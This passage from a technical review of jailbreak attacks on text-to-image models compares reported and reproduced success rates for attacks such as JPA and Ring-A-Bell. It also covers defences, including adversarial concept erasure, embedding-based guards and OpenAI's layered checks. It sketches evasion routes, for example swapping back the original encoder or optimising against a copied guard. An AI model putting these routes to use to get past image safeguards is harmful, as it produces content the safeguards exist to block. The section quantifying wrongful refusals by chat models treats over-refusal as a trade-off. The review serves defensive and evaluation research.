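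Ma and colleagues do not report a similar test for JPA. Their summary table marks JPA as able to get past image checkers and Ring-A-Bell as unable to. The Ring-A-Bell entry contradicts that method's own results, in which 29 of 95 nudity prompts got past the checker on an otherwise unprotected model. The only evidence about JPA and image checkers comes from online services, whose safeguards Ma and colleagues could not inspect.

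### Trials on online services

Ma and colleagues tried JPA on DALL·E 2, Midjourney, Stability AI's service and PIXART-α, and printed unsafe pictures from all four. According to the first version of the paper, they attacked ESD, selected the prompts that worked best, and sent those to the services. They used a much larger λ than in their main tests. The pictures show that JPA can get unsafe images from all four, but not how many prompts failed at either stage.

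The published version adds success rates for two of the services. JPA succeeded in 11.97% of attempts on DALL·E 2 and 7.04% on Stability AI's service, which is consistent with 17 and 10 successes out of 142 prompts. With so few successes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 8% to 18% for DALL·E 2 and from 4% to 13% for Stability AI. Since roughly nine in ten attempts failed, the paper's claim that JPA can "bypass all safety checkers" is true only in the sense that JPA got past each system at least once.

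Ma and colleagues also do not report how often the unaltered prompts or random text succeeded on the two services, so it is unclear how much the attack itself contributed to these rates. They say that QF-Attack never succeeded and that Ring-A-Bell's prompts were unusable without manual editing, but give no result for SneakyPrompt.

The average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original prompts was 0.242 on DALL·E 2 and 0.230 on Stability AI's service. Both are below the minimum of 0.26 that Ma and colleagues required of SneakyPrompt, so the claim of high fidelity is weaker for these services than for the open models.

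The Ring-A-Bell team's trials in 2023 involved much more manual work. The team found that Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of its original nudity prompts. It therefore edited the prompts by hand, changing words that a filter would recognise and adding harmless text around them. Instead of success rates, it reports the average number of tokens it had to adapt in each prompt before the service produced the concept:

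| Service | Tokens adapted for nudity | Tokens adapted for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.33 | 0 |

For nudity on the first three services, the edits affected more than twice as many tokens as the automatic search had produced. A person therefore wrote most of the final prompt, and the result depends on that person's skill and patience. The numbers are more useful for comparing the services. Midjourney and Gen-2 resisted requests for nudity much more than requests for violence, while DALL·E 2 resisted both. The team attributes DALL·E 2's resistance to its filtered training data and its checks on both prompts and pictures.

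The team also tested whether the automatic part contributed anything on DALL·E 2, running several variants of one prompt five times each. The original prompt failed all five times with harmless text around it, and all five times with both kinds of edit. Ring-A-Bell's version succeeded three times with the harmless text and five times with both edits. This suggests that the edits got the request past the filters while the attack's text supplied the concept. The result is clear for this prompt, but the team tested only one prompt and chose it themselves.

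JPA's search excludes a fixed list of sensitive words, so its prompts need no manual editing. This is a practical advantage over Ring-A-Bell, because an automatic attack can test a system with many more prompts. A word list is also a poor test of a service's prompt filter, since JPA's prompts don't contain the listed words.

### Starting from safe prompts

I2P prompts often produce the unwanted content even without an attack. On unprotected Stable Diffusion, 53% of the Ring-A-Bell team's unaltered nudity prompts produced nudity. JPA keeps the original wording, so it often only has to restore content that the prompt would already produce on an unprotected model.

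Ma and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that JPA works less well with entirely safe prompts, but the limitations section of the published version covers only the need to ask ChatGPT for pairs of opposites.

The first version included a trial with safe prompts. Ma and colleagues selected 50 I2P prompts with nudity and violence scores of 0% and tried to add "zombie" and "African" to the pictures. They call both "dangerous concepts", although "African" is not a harm. The example pictures show the added concepts, but they give no success rate, and they used the same large λ as in the online examples. The trial shows that JPA can add a concept to some harmless prompts, but not how often it can add nudity or violence on a safeguarded model.

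## Independent reproductions and shared benchmarks

Ma and colleagues ran all the tests of JPA described so far. In June 2026, Sheng and colleagues published an independent check using PixJail, their system that uses language models to turn a paper about an attack into a working program. They rebuilt eleven attacks, including JPA and Ring-A-Bell, and ran each one under the conditions of its own paper and then under a shared protocol. JPA succeeded 91.1% of the time in the first test and about half the time on the open models in the second. On GPT-image-2, a closed image generator from OpenAI, it succeeded 3.3% of the time.

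### Each attack under its own conditions

PixJail divides the work among four language models. One reads the paper and any published code and writes a specification, another writes the program, a third compares the two and flags what to correct, and a fourth looks for the cause of wrong results. The system builds the attack and its evaluation separately, because the success rate depends on the prompts, filter and judge as well as the attack. PixJail took about 13 minutes per attack on average. Sheng and colleagues then checked the evaluation code by hand, with help from a language model.

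In the table, "bypass" means that the picture only had to get past a filter. The other rates also require harmful content.

| Attack | Target | Authors' code available | Measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Bypass | 100% | 100% |
| MMA-Diffusion (MMA) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | Success | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| DACA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Success | 30% | 28.3% |
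| Ring-A-Bell | SLD | Yes | Success | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| JPA | SLD | Yes | Success | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| JailFuzzer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Bypass | 100% | 100% |
| HTS | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | Bypass | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| DiffZOO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Success | 59% | 59.6% |
| PGJ | SDXL | No | Success | 100% | 92.8% |
| R2A | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | Success | 90% | 73.9% |
| Low-Effort | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | Success in four attempts | 71.5% | 71.8% |

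Sheng and colleagues report an average error of 2.1% and a median of 0%, but these figures let errors in opposite directions cancel, such as those in the reruns of HTS (7.9 points too high) and PGJ (7.2 points too low). The absolute error averages 3.8 points, with a median of 1.7. It averages 1.4 points for the seven attacks with published code and 7.9 for the four without. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which describes an earlier system for attacks on language models, also reports a signed average, 0.26 points over 30 attacks.

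PixJail's procedure also makes agreement more likely by rebuilding the program if the first result is too far from the published rate, then keeping whichever version comes closer. This helps find mistakes, but it also favours a version that reproduces an exaggerated rate over one that correctly contradicts it.

The close match for JPA is good evidence that the released code works and that the published figure is not a typing error. The rerun allowed only one attempt per prompt, which makes it less likely that JPA's high rate came from generating many pictures and counting the best. This is still possible, because one attempt may include a search that checks pictures as it runs. PixJail adapted the released code, so any error in it could have carried over to the rerun.

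The rerun covers only one of JPA's results. Sheng and colleagues don't state the strength of SLD, but 90.9% is the rate Ma and colleagues reported for nudity on SLD-Medium. (For "SLD", the PixJail paper cites a different method with the same abbreviation, apparently by mistake.) SLD-Medium was one of the easier safeguards in the original tests, and random text succeeded against it 75% of the time. The rerun leaves out both random text and ESD, the only safeguard on which JPA had a clear lead over Ring-A-Bell.

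The reruns also don't compare JPA directly with Ring-A-Bell. Their rates of 91.1% and 90.5% are almost equal, but each attack ran under its own paper's conditions. Ring-A-Bell's published rate of 93.7% may not be for SLD, because Ring-A-Bell reports 93.68% for nudity on unprotected Stable Diffusion and 91.58% for the same attack on SLD-Medium.

### All eleven under one protocol

In the second test, Sheng and colleagues ran every attack with the same prompts, safety filter and judge, using the settings from each attack's own paper. A picture counted as a success only if it got past the filter and satisfied the judge.

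| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 94.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 2.4% |
| R2A | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| HTS | 64.1% | 64.1% | 75.7% | 2.7% |
| PGJ | 63.5% | 69.6% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| DiffZOO | 63.0% | 59.1% | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-Effort | 62.2% | 63.1% | 91.1% | 1.9% |
| MMA | 60.3% | 59.7% | 52.7% | 0.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 53.0% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
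| JailFuzzer | 50.3% | 55.2% | 67.4% | 1.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 49.7% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 3.1% |
| JPA | 49.7% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.3% |

JPA is at or near the bottom on all three open models, but only R2A beats it on GPT-image-2. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, which we need to judge how much these rankings mean. It may have been 181, since 27 of the 33 rates for the open models match a whole number of successes out of 181. With 181 prompts, the margin of error near 50% would be about 7 points either way. JPA would then be clearly behind DACA and R2A on all three open models, but its gap to Ring-A-Bell on SDXL could be due to chance. On GPT-image-2, JPA would have six successes and R2A seven, so their order there means very little.

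The four attacks that reword a request in ordinary language (DACA, R2A, PGJ and Low-Effort) rank highest on SDXL. PGJ and Low-Effort also improve by more than 20 points between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, while JPA gains only 3. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a more capable generator gives attackers more to exploit. That would fit the results for PGJ and Low-Effort, because a model that follows ordinary language better should also follow a disguised request better. It fits JPA less well, because JPA's added text comes from a search on CLIP.

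The paper's text describes nine attacks in the shared test, but its table lists eleven. The text also counts six attacks with published code where there are seven. Its average success rates of 65.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 74.7% on SDXL leave out JPA and HTS. With them, the averages are 63.9% and 72.8%. Sheng and colleagues probably added these two attacks late and didn't update the text. The mismatches are a reason to want the code, though they don't make JPA's rates wrong. Sheng and colleagues promise to release the code once a venue accepts the paper.

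The shared test also has no results for unaltered prompts or random text, so it can't show how much of JPA's 49.7% comes from the attack. JPA ran at only one setting, so the test provides no evidence about whether λ controls the strength of a concept.

### Why JPA's rate fell from 91% to 50%

The two results don't contradict each other, because the prompts, filter, judge and target all changed. The change of target should have helped JPA, since the earlier model was guided by SLD and ordinary Stable Diffusion has no concept removal. The other changes must therefore explain the drop on the open models, and their combined effect was probably larger than the drop itself. This reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-image-2, which is a closed service with its own safeguards.

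Because the shared test uses ordinary models, it also doesn't recheck JPA's main claim, which is that it can bring back a concept that a safeguard has removed. On a model that can still draw the concept, that ability gives JPA no advantage over an attack that merely disguises the request.

Sheng and colleagues don't name the shared prompts, filter or judge, so readers can't tell how much of the drop is due to each. Two other benchmarks show how much each can affect results, although neither tested JPA.

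#### The prompts

For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) had people relabel all 4,703 I2P prompts. According to the supplement, five annotators labeled the prompts independently, then jointly discussed any prompt on which fewer than three agreed. They classified 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant and 35.1% as copyright problems, a category that I2P doesn't have. They labeled only 122 prompts (2.6%) as nudity or sexual content. Ma and colleagues used 142 I2P prompts for their nudity tests, so at least 20 of those must have received a different label.

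Jin and colleagues treat these differences as errors in I2P. That is partly unfair, because Schramowski and colleagues had collected prompts through the pictures those prompts produced, and an innocent-sounding prompt can still produce a nude. Such prompts are useful for testing an image generator but less suitable for testing a prompt filter, which receives only the text and may correctly let them through.

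In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues instead tried to make the harmful request explicit. They gathered 12,251 prompts from earlier collections and language models, had a model rewrite them more clearly, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and dropped the prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content. The remaining 6,432 prompts fall into six categories and 14 subcategories, and each has a note explaining what makes its pictures risky.

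Without any attack, these prompts produced risky pictures 74.1% of the time across eight models, compared with 32.0% for I2P. This comparison inevitably favors these prompts somewhat, because two of the eight models were used to help select them, but the averages on the other six are still 73.0% and 33.5%. The choice of prompts alone can therefore more than double the measured risk.

The combination of model and harm also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that PixArt-α, one of the models on which Ma and colleagues demonstrated JPA, produced the requested content for only 20.8% of prompts for explicit sexual content, compared with 91.2% of prompts for blood and 92.8% of prompts for weapons or conflict. A violent picture from this model is therefore weak evidence that an attack succeeded.

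#### The detector

Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on human-labelled pictures from ten generators, 5,439 of them unsafe and 6,000 safe. The table shows the share of each group that a checker flagged.

| Checker | Unsafe pictures flagged | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
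| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

If an attack produces unsafe pictures 60% of the time, these error rates would give a measured success rate of 53% with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Q16 and 2.5% with OpenAI's moderation tool. Changing the judge alone could therefore produce a drop as large as JPA's.

These error rates depend on the mix of harms. Zhang and colleagues found that Q16 detected an average of 47.9% of risky pictures across their 14 subcategories, close to Jin and colleagues' result, but the rate was 94.8% for terrifying pictures and 0.2% for company logos. A detector for sexual images did very well within its own category but averaged only 17.1% overall. Neither detector is suitable for scoring a shared benchmark that covers many kinds of harm.

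#### The filter

Jin and colleagues also ran five attacks, including Ring-A-Bell, on 400 prompts. Their setup had GPT-4o-mini check each prompt, the Multihead Detector check each picture, and GPT-4o judge whatever got through. All five attacks also appear in the PixJail test, and both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | PixJail, shared protocol | JailbreakDiffBench |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 95.0% | 8.25% |
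| PGJ | 69.6% | 5.75% |
| MMA | 59.7% | 4.75% |
| SneakyPrompt | 54.7% | 7.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.3% | 0.50% |

The prompt filter is the most likely reason for much of the gap, though the prompts and judges may also have differed. GPT-4o-mini flagged 98.5% of a separate set of prompts from MMA, while a simple word list flagged 13.2%. Jin and colleagues attribute Ring-A-Bell's very low rate to the random-looking tokens in its prompts, which a language model can easily detect.

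Stricter filtering also flags more harmless prompts, which these success rates don't measure. GPT-4o caught 90.8% of unsafe prompts but flagged 54.8% of harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini did better when its instructions included examples, catching 76.6% of unsafe prompts and flagging 6.7% of harmless ones.

### How the order of the attacks changes

A new protocol changes the ranking of the attacks as well as their rates. DACA had the lowest rate of the eleven when Sheng and colleagues ran each attack under its own conditions, and the highest on all three open models under the shared protocol. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its target in both tests, its rate rose from 28.3% to 94.5%.

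The reshuffling comes partly from how success is defined. SneakyPrompt, JailFuzzer and HTS had bypass rates between 89% and 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their rates fell to between 50% and 64% when the picture also had to fulfil the harmful request. Jin and colleagues found an even larger gap for DACA and PGJ. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of DACA's prompts and 52% of PGJ's got a picture past both checkers, but the judge found harm for only about 8% and 6% of all prompts.

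In Jin and colleagues' results, the bypass rates for the other three attacks (SneakyPrompt, MMA and Ring-A-Bell) exactly equal their success rates on all seven models, which looks odd. For the rates to match, the judge would have had to find harm in every one of about 370 pictures that the image checker had passed as safe. Jin and colleagues may have recorded bypasses differently for these attacks, so it is safer to compare the success rates.

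The ranking by success rate also depends on the target model. DACA led on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SneakyPrompt led on five of the other six models and tied with DACA on the sixth. The differences are small, often only a few prompts out of 400, so SneakyPrompt's lead on any single model could be due to chance. Ring-A-Bell came last on every model, and on all but one the margin was too large for chance to explain easily.

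The type of filter can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters. MMA did well against a keyword list, because its search replaces forbidden words with invented strings, but it did worst against a classifier based on the meaning of the whole prompt. Attacks that used a language model to rephrase the request did better against that classifier. Jin and colleagues also found MMA weak against the same classifier, which caught 98.1% of their MMA prompts.

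Zhang and colleagues' keyword list would probably miss more risky prompts in ordinary use than it did in their test, because they built it from the same prompts they tested it on. It recognised 92.9% of those prompts, whereas the word list that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 15.6% of unsafe prompts.

Like MMA, JPA uses gradients through a text encoder to find text that avoids forbidden words but keeps a harmful meaning in the embedding. A classifier based on meaning might therefore catch JPA's prompts as easily as it caught MMA's. But JPA keeps the user's original wording, which could make its prompts look more natural, so only a direct test would show whether the classifier catches them as easily.

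## Newer safeguards, in tests and in deployed services

The safeguards in Ma and colleagues' main tests date from 2022 and 2023, before Ring-A-Bell and JPA came out. Researchers have since trained concept-removal methods to resist adversarial prompts and built guards that classify a prompt by its embedding or meaning instead of its words. Companies have also moved to different kinds of image generators, and some now use language models to check both the request and the finished picture.

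### Removal trained against adversarial prompts

ESD trains the U-Net to stop drawing a concept when the prompt names it. An adversarial prompt doesn't name it, so several newer methods search for such prompts during training and remove their effect too. In outline, they look for weights θ that minimise

erase(θ, c*) + γ · preserve(θ)

Here c* is the prompt that currently best brings the concept back. The "erase" term measures how strongly the model still responds to c*, the "preserve" term measures the damage to unrelated pictures, and γ sets the weight of that damage. A change to θ can disable one adversarial prompt and leave another working, so training alternates between finding a new c* and updating θ.

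The methods differ in what they search for and which part of the model they change. RACE, as *SuMa* describes it, finds adversarial tokens with a faster version of UnlearnDiff's search, erases them with ESD's training penalty, and repeats. STEREO collects invented words that restore the concept, then erases all of them from the original model at once. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Of the three, AdvUnlearn matters most for an attack that uses only the text encoder, because the public copy of CLIP no longer matches the target model's encoder.

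Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested 13 removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Ring-A-Bell prompts. They prepared 150 prompts for nudity, 248 for violence and 103 for horror, and generated ten pictures from each. Their measure is the share of unsafe pictures that a method eliminates. If the original model draws 1,000 unsafe pictures and the protected one draws 80, the method has eliminated 92%. The table gives this share for nine of the methods. (MACE fine-tunes the U-Net's cross-attention using unsafe example pictures.)

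| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 93.85% | 99.96% | 90.48% | 96.09% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.05% | 99.69% | 83.57% | 93.96% |
| MACE | 91.91% | 91.71% | 59.52% | 84.99% |
| SLD-Strong | 51.45% | 89.44% | 69.24% | 73.59% |
| UCE | 49.45% | 48.52% | 33.17% | 45.57% |
| Negative prompt | 6.02% | 51.00% | 36.67% | 34.25% |
| SLD-Medium | 2.97% | 51.96% | 28.26% | 32.01% |
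| ESD-u | 44.33% | 14.92% | 17.03% | 24.35% |
| ESD-x | 10.86% | 18.41% | 11.12% | 14.57% |

AdvUnlearn let through no more than 119 nude pictures out of 1,500, far fewer than either version of ESD. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its adversarial training and call it the most robust method, although SLD-Max eliminated slightly more. They discount SLD because anyone who runs the model can remove it from the code. That is a good reason not to rely on SLD in a downloadable model, but users of an online service can't edit its code.

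The SLD-Max result also shows how much these percentages depend on the test. In the Ring-A-Bell team's own results, SLD-Max reduced the success rate for nudity by only 55%. Chen and colleagues used a different classifier and gave all the text-based methods a shared list of 14 keywords to suppress, and either change could explain part of the gap. AdvUnlearn's 92% could therefore be quite different in another test. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Ring-A-Bell's success rate ranged from 13% to 83%, depending on the removal method.

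Stronger removal usually makes pictures of other things worse. Chen and colleagues generated pictures from 10,000 everyday captions and compared them with real photographs using FID, where lower is better. ESD-u scored 17.8, SLD-Medium 24.0, SLD-Max 33.4 and MACE 51.2, so two of the three methods that best resisted Ring-A-Bell did clearly worse than ESD-u. AdvUnlearn also lost some picture quality and took the longest to train of the fine-tuning methods. *SuMa* reports that STEREO's FID is nearly double that of ordinary removal methods, and Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested STEREO.

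RECE avoids long training by repeatedly calculating new weights directly. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* found RECE slightly more robust to Ring-A-Bell than the paper's own method, but RECE also degraded general concepts.

#### Adapting to the new weights

Ring-A-Bell prepares its prompts without querying the target model, so these tests show how a defence handles an attacker who does not adapt to it. Against AdvUnlearn, an attacker with a copy of the retrained encoder could compute a new concept direction on it. This would achieve little if the training gave "nude" and "clothed" nearly the same embedding, because the new direction would then contain little about nudity. If the training only neutralised the particular prompts it found, the direction may still lead to the concept. Ma and colleagues' main tests include no removal method that changes the encoder, so they don't show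 which case is closer to the truth.

AdvUnlearn retrains only the text encoder, so the U-Net can still draw the concept. The original CLIP encoder is public, and a user who can swap it back in doesn't need an adversarial prompt. AdvUnlearn can therefore protect a service that controls which encoder runs, but it can't do much for a model whose users control every component.

*VisualErase* (2026) criticises RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO more generally for building their robustness around prompts or embeddings connected with the concept. Attackers have meanwhile moved from searching for words to optimising embeddings directly, and then to probes that use pictures and no text. *VisualErase* instead trains the model on the path from noise to picture, without searching for adversarial prompts. Its criticism fits Lu and colleagues' finding that RECE resisted adversarial text but often drew the erased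 concept when finishing a picture that another model had begun. Komaei Koma and colleagues likewise report that removed concepts can still be recovered, although Ring-A-Bell never succeeded under their stricter measure, which also requires a well-made picture that fits the prompt.

### Guards that read the embedding

A guard can block a prompt without changing the generator's weights. Latent Guard, from 2024, compares the prompt's embedding with those of a list of forbidden concepts, so it can flag a prompt that contains none of the forbidden words. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the prompt's embedding back into ordinary language (described in *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). If a string of odd characters has the embedding of a nude scene, the translation should describe that scene, and a filter can then recognise it.

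Both guards detect embeddings close to that of an unsafe prompt, and JPA and Ring-A-Bell rely on producing such embeddings. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off in choosing λ, because a larger value moves the target embedding closer to the concept but should also make the prompt easier to detect.

#### SafeGuider

CLIP adds a token at the end of every prompt. Qi and colleagues found that this token's embedding carries meaning from the whole prompt and differs between harmless and adversarial prompts. The difference was largest for attacks such as Ring-A-Bell and P4D, which insert strange strings of tokens. SafeGuider passes only the end token's embedding to a small three-layer neural network that classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe.

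At most 1.12% of attacks using strange strings succeeded against SafeGuider, compared with at most 5.48% of attacks that replaced explicit words with euphemisms. The commercial moderation services in the same comparison let through between 2% and 99%, depending on the attack. Euphemisms may be harder to catch because they look like ordinary language. This suggests that SafeGuider's network partly learned to recognise strange text as well as harmful meaning. JPA falls somewhere between these two kinds of attack, since it puts text found by search in front of the user's own sentence.

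When SafeGuider classifies a prompt as unsafe, it searches for small changes to the tokens that make the embedding look safe while keeping it close to the original, then generates a picture from the result instead of refusing. All harmless prompts in the test therefore produced a picture, including any that SafeGuider wrongly flagged and altered, so this result doesn't measure how often it wrongly flagged them.

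The changes also eliminated only 82% to 93% of sexually explicit content and 93% to 96% of other harmful content. An operator who refused the flagged prompts instead would avoid the remainder, but would also refuse harmless prompts that the network had flagged by mistake.

#### When the attacker knows about the guard

An attacker who has a copy of the guard can use its output in the search, looking for text that is close to the concept and that the guard accepts. SafeGuider's network reads only the embedding of the end token, while Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives the embeddings of all 77 positions. The end token reflects the whole prompt, so it is hard to keep a concept out of its embedding completely. But that embedding can omit details, and earlier experiments with *TRCE* showed that one or two positions can be enough to make the model generate nudity again.

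A service can make adaptation harder by keeping the guard secret and limiting the number of requests. The attacker then learns only whether each request went through, and has to use a slow search like SneakyPrompt's.

#### InGuard

*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, combines three checks inside the generator. The first averages the prompt's token embeddings and grades the result separately for pornography, gore and a few copyrighted characters. The generator's encoder already computes these embeddings, so the check needs no additional language model. InGuard refuses the worst prompts, passes harmless ones unchanged, and edits the embeddings of those in between.

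The edit is almost the reverse of what JPA does. JPA adds a concept direction to the embedding, while InGuard removes the part of the embedding that lies along stored concept vectors. For one concept vector u of length 1, the calculation is

e′ = e − (e · u) u

In the earlier snow example, where the first number represents snow and the second a harbour, u would be (1, 0). The target was (0.8, 0.9) at λ = 1 and (2.2, 0.9) at λ = 3. The edit turns both into (0, 0.9), so it removes all the snow whatever the value of λ.

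Uselis and colleagues' figures imply that, in real embeddings, two directions for the same concept typically lie about 57 degrees apart. If the guard removed one of them and the attacker had added the other, about 84% (sin 57°) of the added length would remain. InGuard reduces this problem by storing 13 vectors for pornography and 11 for gore, and removing everything in the space they span. How well this works depends on how much of the attacker's direction lies in that space.

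InGuard is also designed to edit only the tokens responsible for the concept, to preserve the rest of the picture. It replaces each token in turn, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the new embedding lies outside the stored concepts. If replacing a token moves the prompt unusually far from those concepts, InGuard edits that token more strongly. The strength rises gradually, because a sharp cut-off would edit one token fully and leave another with nearly the same score untouched. This procedure suits a prompt with one explicit word, but it might work less well if several added tokens conveyed the concept together, since replacing any one of them would change little.

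The third check looks at the developing picture. The newer models in the test predict a velocity v, which is the direction from noise to the finished latent, instead of predicting the noise itself. With t running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), InGuard can estimate the finished latent at any point:

estimate = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

If one number in the latent is 0.5 at t = 0.4 and its velocity is 0.6, the estimate of its final value is 0.5 + (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.86. A classifier checks the estimate partway through generation and stops the process if it finds something unsafe, which saves 50% to 56% of the steps for those requests. As with any image checker, strange wording alone can't get an unsafe image past it.

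In the team's own test on five open models, InGuard kept 97.9% to 98.8% of results safe and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional pair of filters. The team obtained the prompts by having a multimodal model describe real pictures, so the results are evidence about ordinary risky requests, not about JPA or Ring-A-Bell. *InGuard* leaves adversarial rewriting to future work.

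### Old prompts on newer generators

Ma and colleagues prepared their main prompts on the same encoder that the target used. Newer generators often use a large language model as the encoder, which means that a prompt fitted to CLIP faces a component it was not made for. *InGuard* tested what happens by running old prompt sets on its five models with no guard in place. The table shows how often an automatic judge found pornographic content:

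| Model | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.00% | 11.17% | 16.49% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 44.83% | 2.66% | 4.26% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 60.34% | 25.53% | 12.77% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 52.78% | 1.24% | 3.21% |
| InternVL-U | 44.83% | 4.73% | 4.26% |

Ring-A-Bell's prompts still worked about half the time, years after they were prepared for early versions of Stable Diffusion. MMA's prompts did no better than I2P's ordinary prompts on most of the models, although MMA also searches using a text encoder. Ring-A-Bell probably did better because its prompts often include words whose meaning any text encoder would capture. Its developers had to replace such words by hand before online services would accept the prompts. MMA avoids forbidden words and relies on strings that happen to have the right embedding in CLIP, and a different encoder need not embed those strings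 in the same way.

JPA also excludes a list of sensitive words, so its added text may transfer to these models more like MMA's than like Ring-A-Bell's. Ma and colleagues' own test suggests this too, because JPA lost most of its lead over random text when they prepared its prompts on BERT or T5. But JPA keeps the user's original sentence, which a newer encoder may encode more accurately than CLIP did. Any estimate of JPA's success rate on these models is a guess until its prompts are run on them.

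The table also shows that a new architecture is not a safeguard. A better encoder can keep a meaningless string from affecting the image, but it also interprets an explicit or cleverly worded request more accurately. A model that can draw the requested content will often do so if nothing checks the result.

Some services no longer use a separate text encoder and diffusion model. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were diffusion models, but since March 2025 ChatGPT has produced pictures with GPT-4o's own image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. There is no public copy of the component that interprets the prompt, so an outsider can't compute T(p) or a concept direction for it. An attacker who prepares a prompt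 on CLIP can only hope that this very different system interprets the words in a similar way.

JPA's 3.3% success rate on GPT-image-2 in the PixJail test fits this expectation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the checks around it. Ring-A-Bell offers a more informative comparison, with success rates of 3.1% on GPT-image-2 and 45% to 60% on the unguarded open models. The prompts and judges differed, but a gap this large suggests that the checks, or the training of the model behind them, account for much of GPT-image-2's resistance.

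### Checks before and after generation

OpenAI says GPT-4o's image system can stop a request at three stages. The chat model can decline to generate a picture. Classifiers can block the prompt or an uploaded picture, and more classifiers and a reasoning monitor check the result before the user sees it. The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. Unlike Stable Diffusion's original checker, it can consider the request and the policy.

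An attacker has to get past all of these safeguards with the same request. Disguising the prompt helps with the early checks, but the monitor checks the finished picture. That picture still has to contain the unwanted content, and an attack like JPA has no way to disguise it.

#### What chat refusals cost in 2025

OpenAI tested its image safeguards with and without refusals by the chat model. It used conversations from outside testers, synthetic conversations generated from its policies, and prompts that reflected real use. In the table, "safe" is the share of cases in which no output violated OpenAI's policies, and "served" is the share of allowed requests that the system did not refuse.

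| Test | Safe, without chat refusals | Safe, with them | Served, without | Served, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In the synthetic test, adding chat refusals prevented about 6 unsafe outputs per 1,000 cases and blocked another 69 of every 1,000 allowed requests. With the outside testers' conversations, the corresponding rates were 16 and 85 per 1,000. An operator might accept this tradeoff for sexual images of real people but not for cartoon violence.

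Wrongful refusals almost disappear with real-world prompts, where the refusals made a difference of about 3 per 1,000 in each direction. The allowed requests in the red-teaming tests were probably close to the limit of what OpenAI permits, while most people's requests are not. The synthetic test therefore greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would be wrongly refused.

#### Two layers on Images 2.0

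OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much each layer of safeguards contributes. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to violate its policies, and an automatic grader judged each image ten times and took the consensus. Images 2.0 has an ordinary mode and a thinking mode that reasons about the request and can use tools before generating an image.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
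|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The image check is stronger than the prompt check in both modes, as expected if some prompts are worded to conceal the requested content. In ordinary mode, the prompt check still caught 60 violating pictures that the image check missed.

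If the two checks failed independently, they would both miss about 20 of the 685 pictures in ordinary mode (12.7% of 22.8%). They both missed 27, so a picture that gets past one check is somewhat more likely to get past the other. In thinking mode, they both missed 58, compared with the 56 expected if they failed independently. The checks therefore back each other up reasonably well on these prompts. The overlap might be much larger if an attacker looked specifically for requests that fool both.

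Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures, because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. But the checks caught a smaller share of them, presumably because the model had already avoided the obvious cases, so the final rates in the two modes were almost identical.

#### Images 2.5

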